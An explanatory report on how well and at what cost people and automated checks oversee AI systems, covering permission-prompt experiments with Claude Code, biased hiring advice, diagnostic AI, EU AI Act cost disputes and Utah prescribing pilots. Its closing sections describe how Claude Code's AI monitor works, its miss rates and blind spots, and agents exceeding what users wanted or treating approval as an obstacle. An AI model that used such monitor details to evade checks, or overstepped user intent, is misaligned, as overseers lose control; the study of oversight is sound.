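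The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check, another AI system, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and did equally well regardless of session length.

In Anthropic's command-by-command comparison, the automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped just 6 that the automated check let through. So the two together would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 per cent with the automated check alone to 89.6 per cent. Testers caught about 5 per cent of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, which was no better than their usual rate.

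The testers were not working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry to finish. Because each tester saw only one planted command, the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people. Those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest, so some of the apparent fatigue could be a difference in habits. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or for the automated check in this experiment, so readers can't calculate the testers' sensitivity or tell how much harmless work the automated check would have held up. Still, the testers caught only 13.6 per cent of clearly dangerous commands, which gives little reason to expect people to catch subtle ones.

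Data from users are consistent with this, though less conclusive. Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, which may be appropriate, since perhaps 97 per cent of the commands are harmless. The number of users who bypass the prompts is more telling. In June 2026 almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off completely.

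Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may do different kinds of work.

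When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole piece of work, users reject 39 per cent of the plans. This suggests that the same people read what they approve when they are asked rarely and about something they care about. The figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, since people reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, and nobody has counted how many of the rejected plans were dangerous. A single command in the middle of a task is harder to judge because its danger may depend on what the previous twenty commands did.

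Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026, but still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable given the stakes, but judging by these figures, just clicking through prompts would not add much.

### Advice from a biased system

Discrimination is harder to spot than a dangerous command because each decision may look reasonable by itself. The Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites tested whether overseers correct discrimination, and found that professionals followed fair and unfair AI advice equally often. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues present it as a large case study of human oversight in lending and hiring in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), and describe the design in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human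 Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. To represent work, the applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. To represent borrowing, each received a loan of 100 units of play money, which an investment turned into 300, then decided how much to repay. They then trained prediction programs on the results. The "generic" programs used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" programs left out gender and nationality and were less accurate, at about 85 per cent against 91 or 92, although the researchers did not check these figures on separate test data.

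In the second stage, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair program and a third from a generic one. Plus and minus signs on the screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told people with the generic program that it took gender and nationality into account, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

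Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic program, they discriminated against women instead, and Italians also lost out. With the fair program, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias remained. So the warning did not stop the generic program from changing who got the job or the loan.

The professionals often overrode the program's advice. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice, rather than automation bias. But the overrides followed the professionals' own preferences (Germans tended to prefer Germans, and Italians to prefer Italians) and did not cancel out the program's bias. A high override rate therefore does not prove that overseers are correcting anything.

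The pay may explain part of the result. Recruiters earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower had repaid more. Most participants would have maximized their pay by always following the program, whether it was fair or generic, and nobody earned anything for being fair. That limits what we can conclude from the experiment about overseers whose employers reward fairness, but many real recruiters and loan officers work under similar incentives.

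The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Joint Research Centre unit behind the study, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. Thirteen of the professionals took part in interviews and workshops, where participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues propose that organisations monitor the results of AI-supported decisions and review overrides. They also suggest limiting overrides to matters that only a person can judge, such as an applicant's unusual circumstances.

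### Why reliable systems are harder to check

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, raised similar doubts in 2022, before either experiment. He surveyed policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and, according to Laux's summary, concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the required oversight. They rely on algorithms too much in some situations and too little in others, and are bad at judging whether a prediction is accurate. Laux adds that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases.

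Laux followed Green in looking for a remedy in the design of institutions, and proposed principles of institutionalised distrust in 2023. In 2024, the European Union adopted the oversight duty, and Sterz and colleagues published their four conditions. Some researchers still criticise the law. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, calls the AI Act's oversight mandate "at best, empirically naïve", because the mandate concentrates on reducing risk, where the evidence for oversight is weak. But the article also mentions promising cases, including a 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues of people who worked with erroneous algorithmic scores.

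A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, which pooled the results of many separate experiments, gave these doubts broader support. According to In-Mind's account, when an AI system is better than people at a task, the two together may do slightly better than people alone but tend to do worse than the AI alone. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on which comparison they choose. A vendor can truthfully tell a hospital that doctors diagnose better with its tool, even if the tool is more accurate without them.

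In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* gives examples from medicine, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews. In work by Li and colleagues (2022) on lung cancer in CT scans, experienced radiologists were right about 60 per cent of the time and the AI system about 80 per cent. Radiologists who used the system still did worse than the system alone.

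The article draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey about why highly reliable systems often lead to disappointing results. Earlier research was mostly about people who trusted faulty machines. In flight simulations, for instance, experienced pilots made dangerous decisions after bad advice. With a very reliable system, the more frequent problem is that the machine is right and the person disagrees. In-Mind offers several explanations:

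- The person who answers for a decision wants to contribute something, and approving the machine's answer every time feels wrong even when it would give the best results.
- People act as if a system were less reliable than it is, even after seeing its accuracy figures.
- They are readier to dismiss advice from a machine than the same advice from a person.

The screen rarely indicates which answers are wrong, so an overseer would already have to know the correct answer to follow the system only when it is right.

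*Leaving money on the table* (2025), a laboratory experiment with 127 participants, tested how reliability affects the use of advice. Participants had to pick out signals with and without a diagnostic aid, and they used the aid less efficiently as it became more useful. Their results may still improve with a better aid, but they miss a growing share of the possible improvement.

These findings seem to contradict Anthropic's, whose testers accepted almost everything. Both patterns can come from low sensitivity, where the decision to accept an output depends little on whether it is right, combined with different criteria for accepting outputs. In a coding session, each refusal interrupts the tester's own work, so approving is easier. A recruiter choosing between two applicants loses no time by ignoring the program, and may enjoy using personal judgement. If this explanation is correct, campaigns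 against automation bias could just turn people who approve too much into people who override too much.

### When the system is the better diagnostician

Errors are harder to catch when the system is much better at the task than the person checking it. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of virtual doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, explains that most medical tests of language models use fixed case descriptions or multiple-choice questions, whereas a doctor forms a suspicion, gathers more evidence and revises it. Microsoft's test therefore required both the AI system and the physicians to ask questions and order examinations step by step before naming a disease.

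A Microsoft AI system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 complicated cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026). General physicians were right in 22 per cent without reference works and 36 per cent with them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on a separate set of emergency cases, which were closer to ordinary practice, the system was right in 80 per cent and the physicians in 47 per cent.

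If one of these physicians oversaw the system and substituted their own diagnosis whenever the two disagreed, accuracy would drop from 83 to 36 per cent. If the two made their mistakes independently, then in 100 cases the system would be right and the physician wrong in about 53, and the physician right and the system wrong in about 6. A physician who overrode the system only in those 6 cases would raise accuracy to 89 per cent, but would have to pick them out from about 59 disagreements in which one of the two is right. The true number may be lower than 6, because cases the system gets wrong are probably difficult for physicians too.

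A narrower gap doesn't remove the problem. *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a tool that is right in 90 per cent of cases and doctors who are right in 80. Again assuming independent mistakes, only the tool is right in 18 cases out of 100, and only the doctor is right in 8. A doctor who always chose correctly when the two disagreed would raise accuracy from the tool's 90 per cent to 98, but one who overrides the tool at every disagreement lowers it to 80.

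Overrides raise accuracy when the overseer is right more often than the system in the cases they choose to override. This can be true even of an overseer who is less accurate than the system on average. A physician may have information the system lacks, such as that a blood sample came from the wrong patient, or that the patient has just returned from a country where a certain infection is common and nobody entered this in the record. The case for overriding is much weaker when both have used the same information and the physician just has a different feeling about it.

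Overseers might do better than the physicians' 36 per cent in Microsoft's study, which didn't measure oversight directly. The physicians had to find the diagnosis, whereas an overseer has to judge one that is already on the screen, which can be easier. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease can still order the test that confirms it or rules it out. The physicians were also generalists, and hospitals would normally send such cases to specialists. Because the cases were simulated, the study did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. Microsoft is preparing a hospital study in Boston on how the system performs alongside clinicians, which should come closer to measuring oversight.

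### Whether better design raises detection

Many researchers blame such results on badly designed jobs. People who must click "approve" hundreds of times a day will do it badly, but this doesn't show that they would fail at a task that suits them. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* similarly argues that removing people would be ethically unacceptable in many settings, and would limit performance to the machine's level when people and machines together might do better. The evidence for this view is limited, though some of it is encouraging.

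The simplest change is to ask people less often. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 prompts, so fewer prompts should help. But fatigue can explain at most that drop, not why testers approved some 83 per cent of the commands while they were fresh. Asking about whole plans may do more, judging by the 39 per cent of plans that users reject, though someone would have to plant dangerous plans to test this.

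Explanations help people catch errors less than one might expect. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment could see which characteristics had raised or lowered each grade, but this did not lead them to correct the bias. In-Mind argues that details of a system's inner workings are often unhelpful and sometimes confusing, and that knowing which kinds of case the system tends to get wrong would help people more. For example, a baggage screener who knew that a scanner was good at finding knives but poor at finding certain liquids could look harder at bottles.

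Another proposal is to show how confident the system is. Since people have trouble using exact probabilities, In-Mind recommends a few categories such as low, medium and high. The best type of cue also seems to depend on the layout. *Selective Access to Decision Support as a Function of Event Uncertainty* (2025) recommends likelihood cues where the display can merge them with the raw information, for example by shading a suspect area on a scan. Where the cue has to appear separately, a plain yes-or-no cue works better. A confidence score in the corner of a hospital screen might therefore be less useful than a simple alarm.

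Organisations can also plant errors in routine work, as airports do at security checkpoints. Planted errors provide the feedback that the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study said they lacked. They also make threats less rare, so a suspicious shape is more often worth reporting. This should counteract the drift towards approving everything, at least for threats that resemble the planted ones.

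Sending people only the doubtful cases can raise the share of their flags that are real errors. In-Mind describes a system that decides alone when it is confident, and passes a case to a person when it is unsure or when that person is known to be good at that type of case. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 100 errors, the system might mark 1,000 outputs as uncertain, with 60 of the errors among them. An overseer with the same 50 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate would then catch 30 errors and raise 47 false alarms. About 39 per cent of the flags would be real, compared with 9 per cent before.

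Overriding every flag would still do slightly more harm than good. But the overseer has a tenth of the cases and can spend ten times as long on each. If the extra time raises detection to 70 per cent and lowers false alarms to 3 per cent, the overseer corrects 42 errors and makes 28 right answers wrong, so the total falls from 100 errors to 86. This modest gain disappears if the system is confident in its wrong answers, because most of the errors are then among the 9,000 outputs that nobody reviews, where only a random sample would find them.

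## What oversight costs and how to budget for it

Many organisations review only a sample of an AI system's outputs because they can't afford to review them all. When start-ups complain about the cost of human oversight, they usually mean lawyers and paperwork, while hospitals mean radiologists' hours. Only the hospitals' costs rise with every extra case. These differences make it hard to assess, as a single claim, the sceptics' argument that oversight is too expensive to do properly.

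### Where the money goes

Design work and documentation come mostly before release. A provider has to build the stop button, the error dashboard and the logs, and write down what the system can and cannot do. This costs about the same whether the system makes ten decisions or ten million. Overseers' hours grow with the number of outputs they check. Training costs depend on how many overseers there are and how often they leave. Upkeep, such as audits, repairs and revised documents, continues for as long as the system runs.

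Delay is easy to leave out of a budget because nobody bills for it. A vendor earns nothing from a finished product while waiting for a certificate. Once the product is in use, people may have to wait for a reviewer, which can matter a great deal to a patient but hardly matters to someone applying for a course that starts in six months.

### What the European Commission's study counted

Most figures in the public debate go back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone produced for the European Commission. The researchers estimated the cost of five planned requirements, including human oversight, by adapting a method that the German government uses to cost new laws. For each requirement they listed activities such as checking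 data or holding meetings, gave each a number of minutes, and multiplied the total by €32 an hour, the EU average for the information and communication sector. They then added purchases and extra staff. The results apply to a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000.

| Requirement | Hours of work | Total cost, with purchases and extra staff |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86 | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37 | €4,390 |
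| Information for users | 113 | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 79 | €10,733 |
| All five | 343 | €29,277 |

The 27 hours for human oversight consist of ten for hiring staff, nine for upgrading software and eight for training, and cost €864. Renda and colleagues added €500 for software and €6,400 a year for a tenth of an experienced data scientist's time.

The €7,764 covers a modest form of systemic oversight and almost no real-time oversight. With the working year that the study uses elsewhere (260 days of 7.5 hours), a tenth of a job is 195 hours a year, or 45 minutes a day. In that time a data scientist can look at error statistics and investigate an odd pattern, but could review only 15 decisions a day at three minutes each.

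Renda and colleagues acknowledged that the cost of oversight would depend on its form, since it could mean having a person validate every refusal of social security benefits or just putting a stop button in a driverless car. They also said they didn't know how many existing systems had too little oversight, or whether some would need a redesign. Because their method ties costs to the price of the software, two systems worth €170,000 get the same oversight budget even if one makes 20 decisions a day and the other 20,000.

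Experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was too low for people who work on AI. Renda and colleagues kept the figure because these experts worked in the EU's more advanced economies.

### The dispute over 17 per cent

The total of €29,277 is about 17 per cent of €170,000, the one-off price of a system. But the total is a yearly cost, much of it salaries, so the percentage is a poor guide to what a company will spend over ten years. Renda and colleagues also expected many firms to be doing part of the work already. After subtracting that share, they estimated the cost in 2025 at €18,629, or 11 per cent.

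A report by the Center for Data Innovation soon turned the 17 per cent into an estimated cost to the EU economy of €31 billion over five years. The report, which Mueller presented in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act?*, call the Center "a high-profile US lobbyist", though they also criticise the Commission's own cost estimate.

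The €31 billion matches 17 per cent of the higher of the study's two projections for AI investment in the EU, which is about €182 billion from 2021 to 2025. Mueller therefore seems to have applied the full overhead to every AI system in Europe. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objects that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10 per cent of the total, and that the full 17 per cent applies only to firms that do not yet meet any of the requirements. With both corrections, the study's yearly projections add up to €2.4 billion over the same five years, or €4.4 billion including the cost of assessing whether products conform to the law.

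Earlier the same month, Mueller had written in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems the law would treat as high-risk. He was largely right, because the cost rises in proportion to that fraction. But he counted whole sectors as high-risk, making up more than a third of the non-financial economy by value, whereas the Act lists particular uses within sectors. In education, CEPS points out, the duties covered systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, not every program a school might buy.

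Mueller had better support for another disputed number, the "up to €400,000" that a small or medium-sized firm might have to pay. Although CEPS suggested that he had added two of its figures together, the study itself gives €401,450 as the top of its range for a company with 100 employees that brings one product to market and has no quality management system (documented procedures for controlling how it develops and checks its products). This worst-case estimate rests largely on the experience of one expert from the electronics company Philips. Six of the eleven people who answered a workshop survey considered that expert's estimates the most realistic. A firm that already has a quality management system would pay much less.

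The European Commission's own estimate was lower still. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) puts compliance costs at up to 4–5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, plus 2–5 per cent for verification. This estimate leaves out human oversight, which the Commission regards as a running cost for the organisation that uses the system. A separate Commission table gives one-off compliance costs of €6,000–7,000 per application and recurring costs of €5,000–8,000 a year. Over five years, the recurring costs total €25,000–40,000, several times the one-off costs.

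In a newer estimate, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), the head of the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, writes that a firm with 50 workers that makes an AI tool for products such as machines or medical devices would pay €320,000–600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The €320,000 comes from the 2021 study, where it is the top of the range for a 50-person firm without a quality management system. For a firm that has one, the study gives €159,000–202,000. Most established medical device makers have one, according to the study's experts, so even €320,000 is probably too high for many of the firms Bonefeld-Dahl describes. The €600,000 comes from a 2025 study by the German AI Association, and half of it is an annual operating cost.

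Her argument is stronger for projects that never happen. One manufacturer's production lines kept stopping at night because animals triggered the safety light barriers. The firm developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects, but abandoned the project after looking at what the AI Act would require. The stoppages presumably continued, but none of these totals include their cost. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that they had not estimated the cost of entering the market late.

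### Reviewing 10,000 decisions a day

Suppose a bank's AI system makes 10,000 credit decisions a day, and the bank wants a person to approve each one. At three minutes per decision, this takes 500 hours a day. A reviewer can concentrate for perhaps six hours a day, so the bank needs 84 reviewers at work every day, and about 100 on the payroll to allow for holidays and illness. If ten of the 84 are unexpectedly absent, 1,120 decisions will be left unreviewed at the end of the day.

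At €32 an hour, the reviews cost €16,000 a day, or about €4.2 million a year. That is more than 500 times the study's figure for human oversight. Training alone costs more than the study's figure, at €21,504 for eight hours for each of 84 people. The estimate for reviews is also too low, because the bank pays its staff for breaks and meetings too. If it pays for 7.5 hours a day and gets six hours of review from each reviewer, the daily cost is €20,160.

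To judge whether this is money well spent, the bank has to know what it gets for it. The cost of each caught error is

w × t / (p × d)

where w is the hourly wage, t the time per check in hours, p the share of decisions that are wrong and d the detection rate. One check costs €1.60. If 1 per cent of the decisions are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, they catch 50 a day at €320 each. At 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, they catch about 14 a day at roughly €1,180 each. The bank pays the same wages in both cases, and a manager who only counts completed reviews can't tell the difference.

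False alarms add to the cost. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of the correct decisions, a senior colleague has 545 flagged cases to look at each day. At ten minutes each and an assumed €60 an hour, that costs another €5,450 a day and raises the cost per caught error from €320 to €429.

Whether €320 is too much depends on how much the error costs. If a wrongly granted loan loses the bank €5,000 on average, checking every decision is well worth the money. If the system only chooses which leaflet to send a customer, and a wrong leaflet costs €2, the bank should spend its money elsewhere.

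The formula also shows that having people approve every output gets harder to justify as a system improves. When the error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the reviewers do the same work for the same pay, but each caught error costs €3,200 instead of €320. The actual cost may be even higher, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

### Checking fewer cases

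A bank that can't justify employing 84 reviewers can still check some of the decisions. In the table, the wage is still €32 and the error rate is still 1 per cent. The figures for doubtful cases are based on the earlier assumption that the system can flag 1,000 outputs as doubtful and that these contain 60 of the 100 errors.

| Daily plan | Hours | Cost | Errors caught | Cost per caught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
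| All 10,000 decisions, 3 minutes each, 50% detection | 500 | €16,000 | 50 | €320 |
| All 10,000 decisions, 3 minutes each, 13.6% detection | 500 | €16,000 | 14 | €1,180 |
| 500 random decisions, 3 minutes each, 50% detection | 25 | €800 | 2.5 | €320 |
| 1,000 doubtful decisions, 3 minutes each, 50% detection | 50 | €1,600 | 30 | €53 |
| 1,000 doubtful decisions, 30 minutes each, 70% detection | 500 | €16,000 | 42 | €381 |

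Random sampling reduces the bill by 95 per cent, but the cost of catching each error stays the same. The bank still needs the sample to estimate the error rate before it can plan anything else. Careful checks are worth the extra time here because missed errors make the estimate too low. A careful reviewer who finds five errors in 500 decisions can conclude that the error rate is probably between 0.3 and 2.3 per cent. A week of such samples would narrow that range considerably.

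Choosing cases by risk makes each caught error about six times cheaper, if the system accurately flags its doubtful outputs. Spending longer on those cases soon brings smaller returns. Allowing 30 minutes per case instead of three costs the bank an extra €14,400 a day and catches 12 more errors, at €1,200 each. The longer check may still be right for large loans. It also produces fewer false alarms, a benefit the table does not count.

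If the bank reviews only the doubtful cases, it won't notice when the sorting stops working. It can guard against this by also checking 200 random decisions a day from the other 9,000, which costs €320. If the sorting works as assumed, a careful reviewer will find about 18 errors in the 4,000 checks made over 20 working days. About 40 errors would mean that the supposedly safe cases go wrong as often as the rest.

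Risk should include both how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A system may assign 99 per cent confidence to its decision on a €400,000 loan and only 80 per cent to its decision on a €500 loan. If an error costs the whole loan, the expected loss is €4,000 on the large loan and €100 on the small one, so the reviewer should look at the large loan first, despite the higher confidence.

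### Utah's prescribing pilot and the rule of three

A new system has no track record, so a deployer can't estimate its error rate. One way to start is to check every decision, then check fewer as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the US state of Utah allowed Nolla Health to do this with an AI system that issues initial prescriptions for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

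Cost is one reason for loosening the review. Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month. If a physician's time costs $120 an hour (an assumed figure), a three-minute check costs $6, which is more than that monthly fee.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high a system's error rate could be when a check finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 3 per cent and 100 cases, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So when a physician checks 100 prescriptions and finds nothing wrong, an error rate above 3 per cent is unlikely, but a rate of 2 per cent is still quite possible. When n cases contain no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. For 500 cases, the limit is 0.6 per cent.

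For Nolla, this means that 100 clean cases are weak evidence. If the true error rate were 2 per cent, there would be a 13 per cent chance of finding no error among the first 100 patients. About eight of the next 400 would then receive a wrong prescription before a physician looked at it. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, where a typical mistake might cause irritation or no harm, but not for a blood thinner. To show that an error happens less than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers would need about 30,000 cases without one.

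The rule assumes that the reviewer notices every error. If physicians catch only half, the limit doubles, to 6 per cent after 100 clean cases and 1.2 per cent after 500. If they catch 13.6 per cent, the limit after 100 clean cases is about 22 per cent. An organisation that uses early reviews to justify lighter ones later therefore also has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, for example by planting some. The early cases must also resemble the later ones. If the first 100 patients are mostly healthy young adults, their results are weak evidence about the error rate for pregnant women or people with several skin conditions.

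The reviews may turn up errors, and a single error in 100 cases raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3 to about 4.7 per cent. As well as counting patients, a deployer who copies Utah's schedule should therefore decide in advance how many errors would postpone the next stage or send the system back to an earlier one.

An earlier pilot in Utah, in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs, uses larger numbers. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If all 1,250 were free of errors, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.24 per cent. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives a somewhat different account, in which a physician checks the first 250 renewals in each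 class of drugs and then a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting by drug class is safer, because a combined total could hide the fact that a system is reliable with blood pressure tablets but unreliable with antidepressants.

### When output grows faster than reading time

The bank's volume is constant at 10,000 decisions a day, but in software development the amount to review has grown. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's engineers each contributed on average over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its AI model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code contributions in September.

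Suppose an engineer in 2024 contributed 100 lines a day, and a colleague needed 30 minutes to read them. At 45 times that output, the engineer would contribute 4,500 lines a day, which would take the colleague 22.5 hours to read. Someone who spent six hours a day only reading could get through 1,200 lines, or about 27 per cent. If the company required a person to read every line, engineers who spent all their working time on review could handle only 12 times the output of 2024, and they would have no time left to decide what the software should do.

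Hiring doesn't solve this, because the company would need almost four full-time readers for each engineer. Instead, people can read the plan for a change before the AI system writes the code, and then read only the parts where a mistake would be serious, such as code that handles payments or passwords. Tests can cover some of the rest, as can other AI systems, which are much cheaper per check. A company can also ask for less code, since 45 times as many lines doesn't provide 45 times as much useful software, and somebody has to maintain all of it.

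Oversight is too expensive if a person has to read everything a productive AI system writes. That objection is much weaker against reviewing plans and the riskiest few per cent of the code, whose cost an organisation can set in advance.

### Who pays for oversight, and who pays for errors

Renda and colleagues assumed that developers would pass on their compliance costs until developers, deployers and end users shared them equally. This may be roughly right for paperwork in a competitive market. But the deployer initially pays reviewers' wages, and errors often harm someone who chose neither the system nor the level of oversight, such as a rejected job applicant.

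This affects how much oversight an organisation will buy. Suppose a wrong rejection costs the applicant €900 in lost income and the employer €100 in handling the complaint, and catching one costs €320. The check is worth making because it prevents €1,000 of harm, but an employer that considers only its own accounts won't spend €320 to save €100. When such a firm calls oversight too expensive, that may be true only of its own budget.

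Legal liability can correct this by making the company that decides how much to check pay for the errors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring its system during the twelve-month pilot. Nolla's terms of service may not exclude liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the system's outputs, and patients who suffer physical harm can still seek legal remedies under the laws that the agreement leaves in force. Doctronic has acknowledged that the company and its physicians are liable for problems its AI system causes, according to Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists. Both companies therefore have a financial reason to find errors early, in addition to any sampling rules.

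Even a company that pays for all its errors may spend too little on oversight if the worst errors are rare. Suppose one error in 20,000 costs €5 million. Such errors add €250 to the average cost of an error, which is almost enough by itself to justify a €320 check. With 100 errors a day, one this expensive occurs about once in 200 working days, so after six months the company has a roughly even chance of not having seen one. If it hasn't, it will underestimate the average cost if it relies only on its own records. It should therefore budget with figures from other firms or from insurers as well as its own.

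Liability also fails when the company can't pay. A start-up with €1 million in the bank cannot cover €5 million of harm, so the injured person bears most of the loss. The Utah agreement requires Nolla to have the financial resources to deploy its technology responsibly. A regulator could make such a condition more precise by requiring insurance for a stated amount. The insurer would then have its own reasons to ask how many errors the physicians catch.

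## Letting other AI systems do part of the checking

An organisation that can't afford enough human reviewers can have a second AI system check the first one's actions or outputs. The second system lets routine ones through and blocks the others or sends them to a person. After repeated blocks, it hands control back to a person. These checks are fast and cheap, but they make mistakes, sometimes the same ones as the system they are checking.

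### How Claude Code's automated check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of the check that stopped 89 per cent of the planted commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Most actions don't go through the check. Claude Code can read and search files without permission because doing so changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the current project because the user can review and undo the edits later. The check covers riskier actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages and changing files elsewhere on the computer.

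For each of these, a second model first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer is to block, the same model reasons through the action step by step before making a final decision. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also cleared some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. In 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6 per cent with the filter alone to 17 per cent with both stages. With so few cases, the true rate for both stages could be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

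In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, because these could contain an attacker's instructions. OpenAI similarly uses a separate agent to review risky requests in its coding tool Codex. The main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

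When the check blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to do the task or asks the user. This matters because most blocks may be false alarms. If 10 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, a check with these error rates would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones.

After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if no user is present. Three blocks in a row are very unlikely to be chance. If false alarms were independent and occurred 0.4 per cent of the time, any given three actions in a row would all trigger one about once in 16 million times. Either the agent keeps trying something risky, or something about the task regularly sets off the check, and the user can probably tell which.

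### What people add to an automated check

A person and an automated check catch more together than separately only if the person notices some of what the check misses. In the permission-prompt experiment, the testers stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check missed. If their errors had been independent of the check's, they would have been expected to stop about 16 (13.6 per cent), and the chance of stopping 6 or fewer would have been about 3 in 1,000. They probably stopped fewer because some dangerous commands were hard for both the testers and the check to detect.

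If the errors had been independent, the combined share of commands stopped would have been about 90.5 per cent instead of 89.6, so the shared blind spots lowered that share by about one percentage point. The testers' low detection rate mattered more, since a reviewer who caught half of the 116 would have raised the total to 94.5 per cent.

People have more to offer on tasks where they are about as good as the AI system. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 416 people and several AI models to 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan was unsafe or a model was lying. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5 per cent of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. The people were right and the model was wrong on 12.7 per cent, so someone who always knew which to believe would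 have scored 78 per cent.

Nobody has a reliable way of knowing that. Shi and colleagues tried to choose between the answers using measures such as each side's confidence. Across 260 combinations of methods and data, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was more accurate. Showing people the model's suggestions didn't solve the problem either. Unaided groups were right on 36.7 per cent of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6 per cent for groups who could see three suggested answers. The comparison wasn't randomised, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference.

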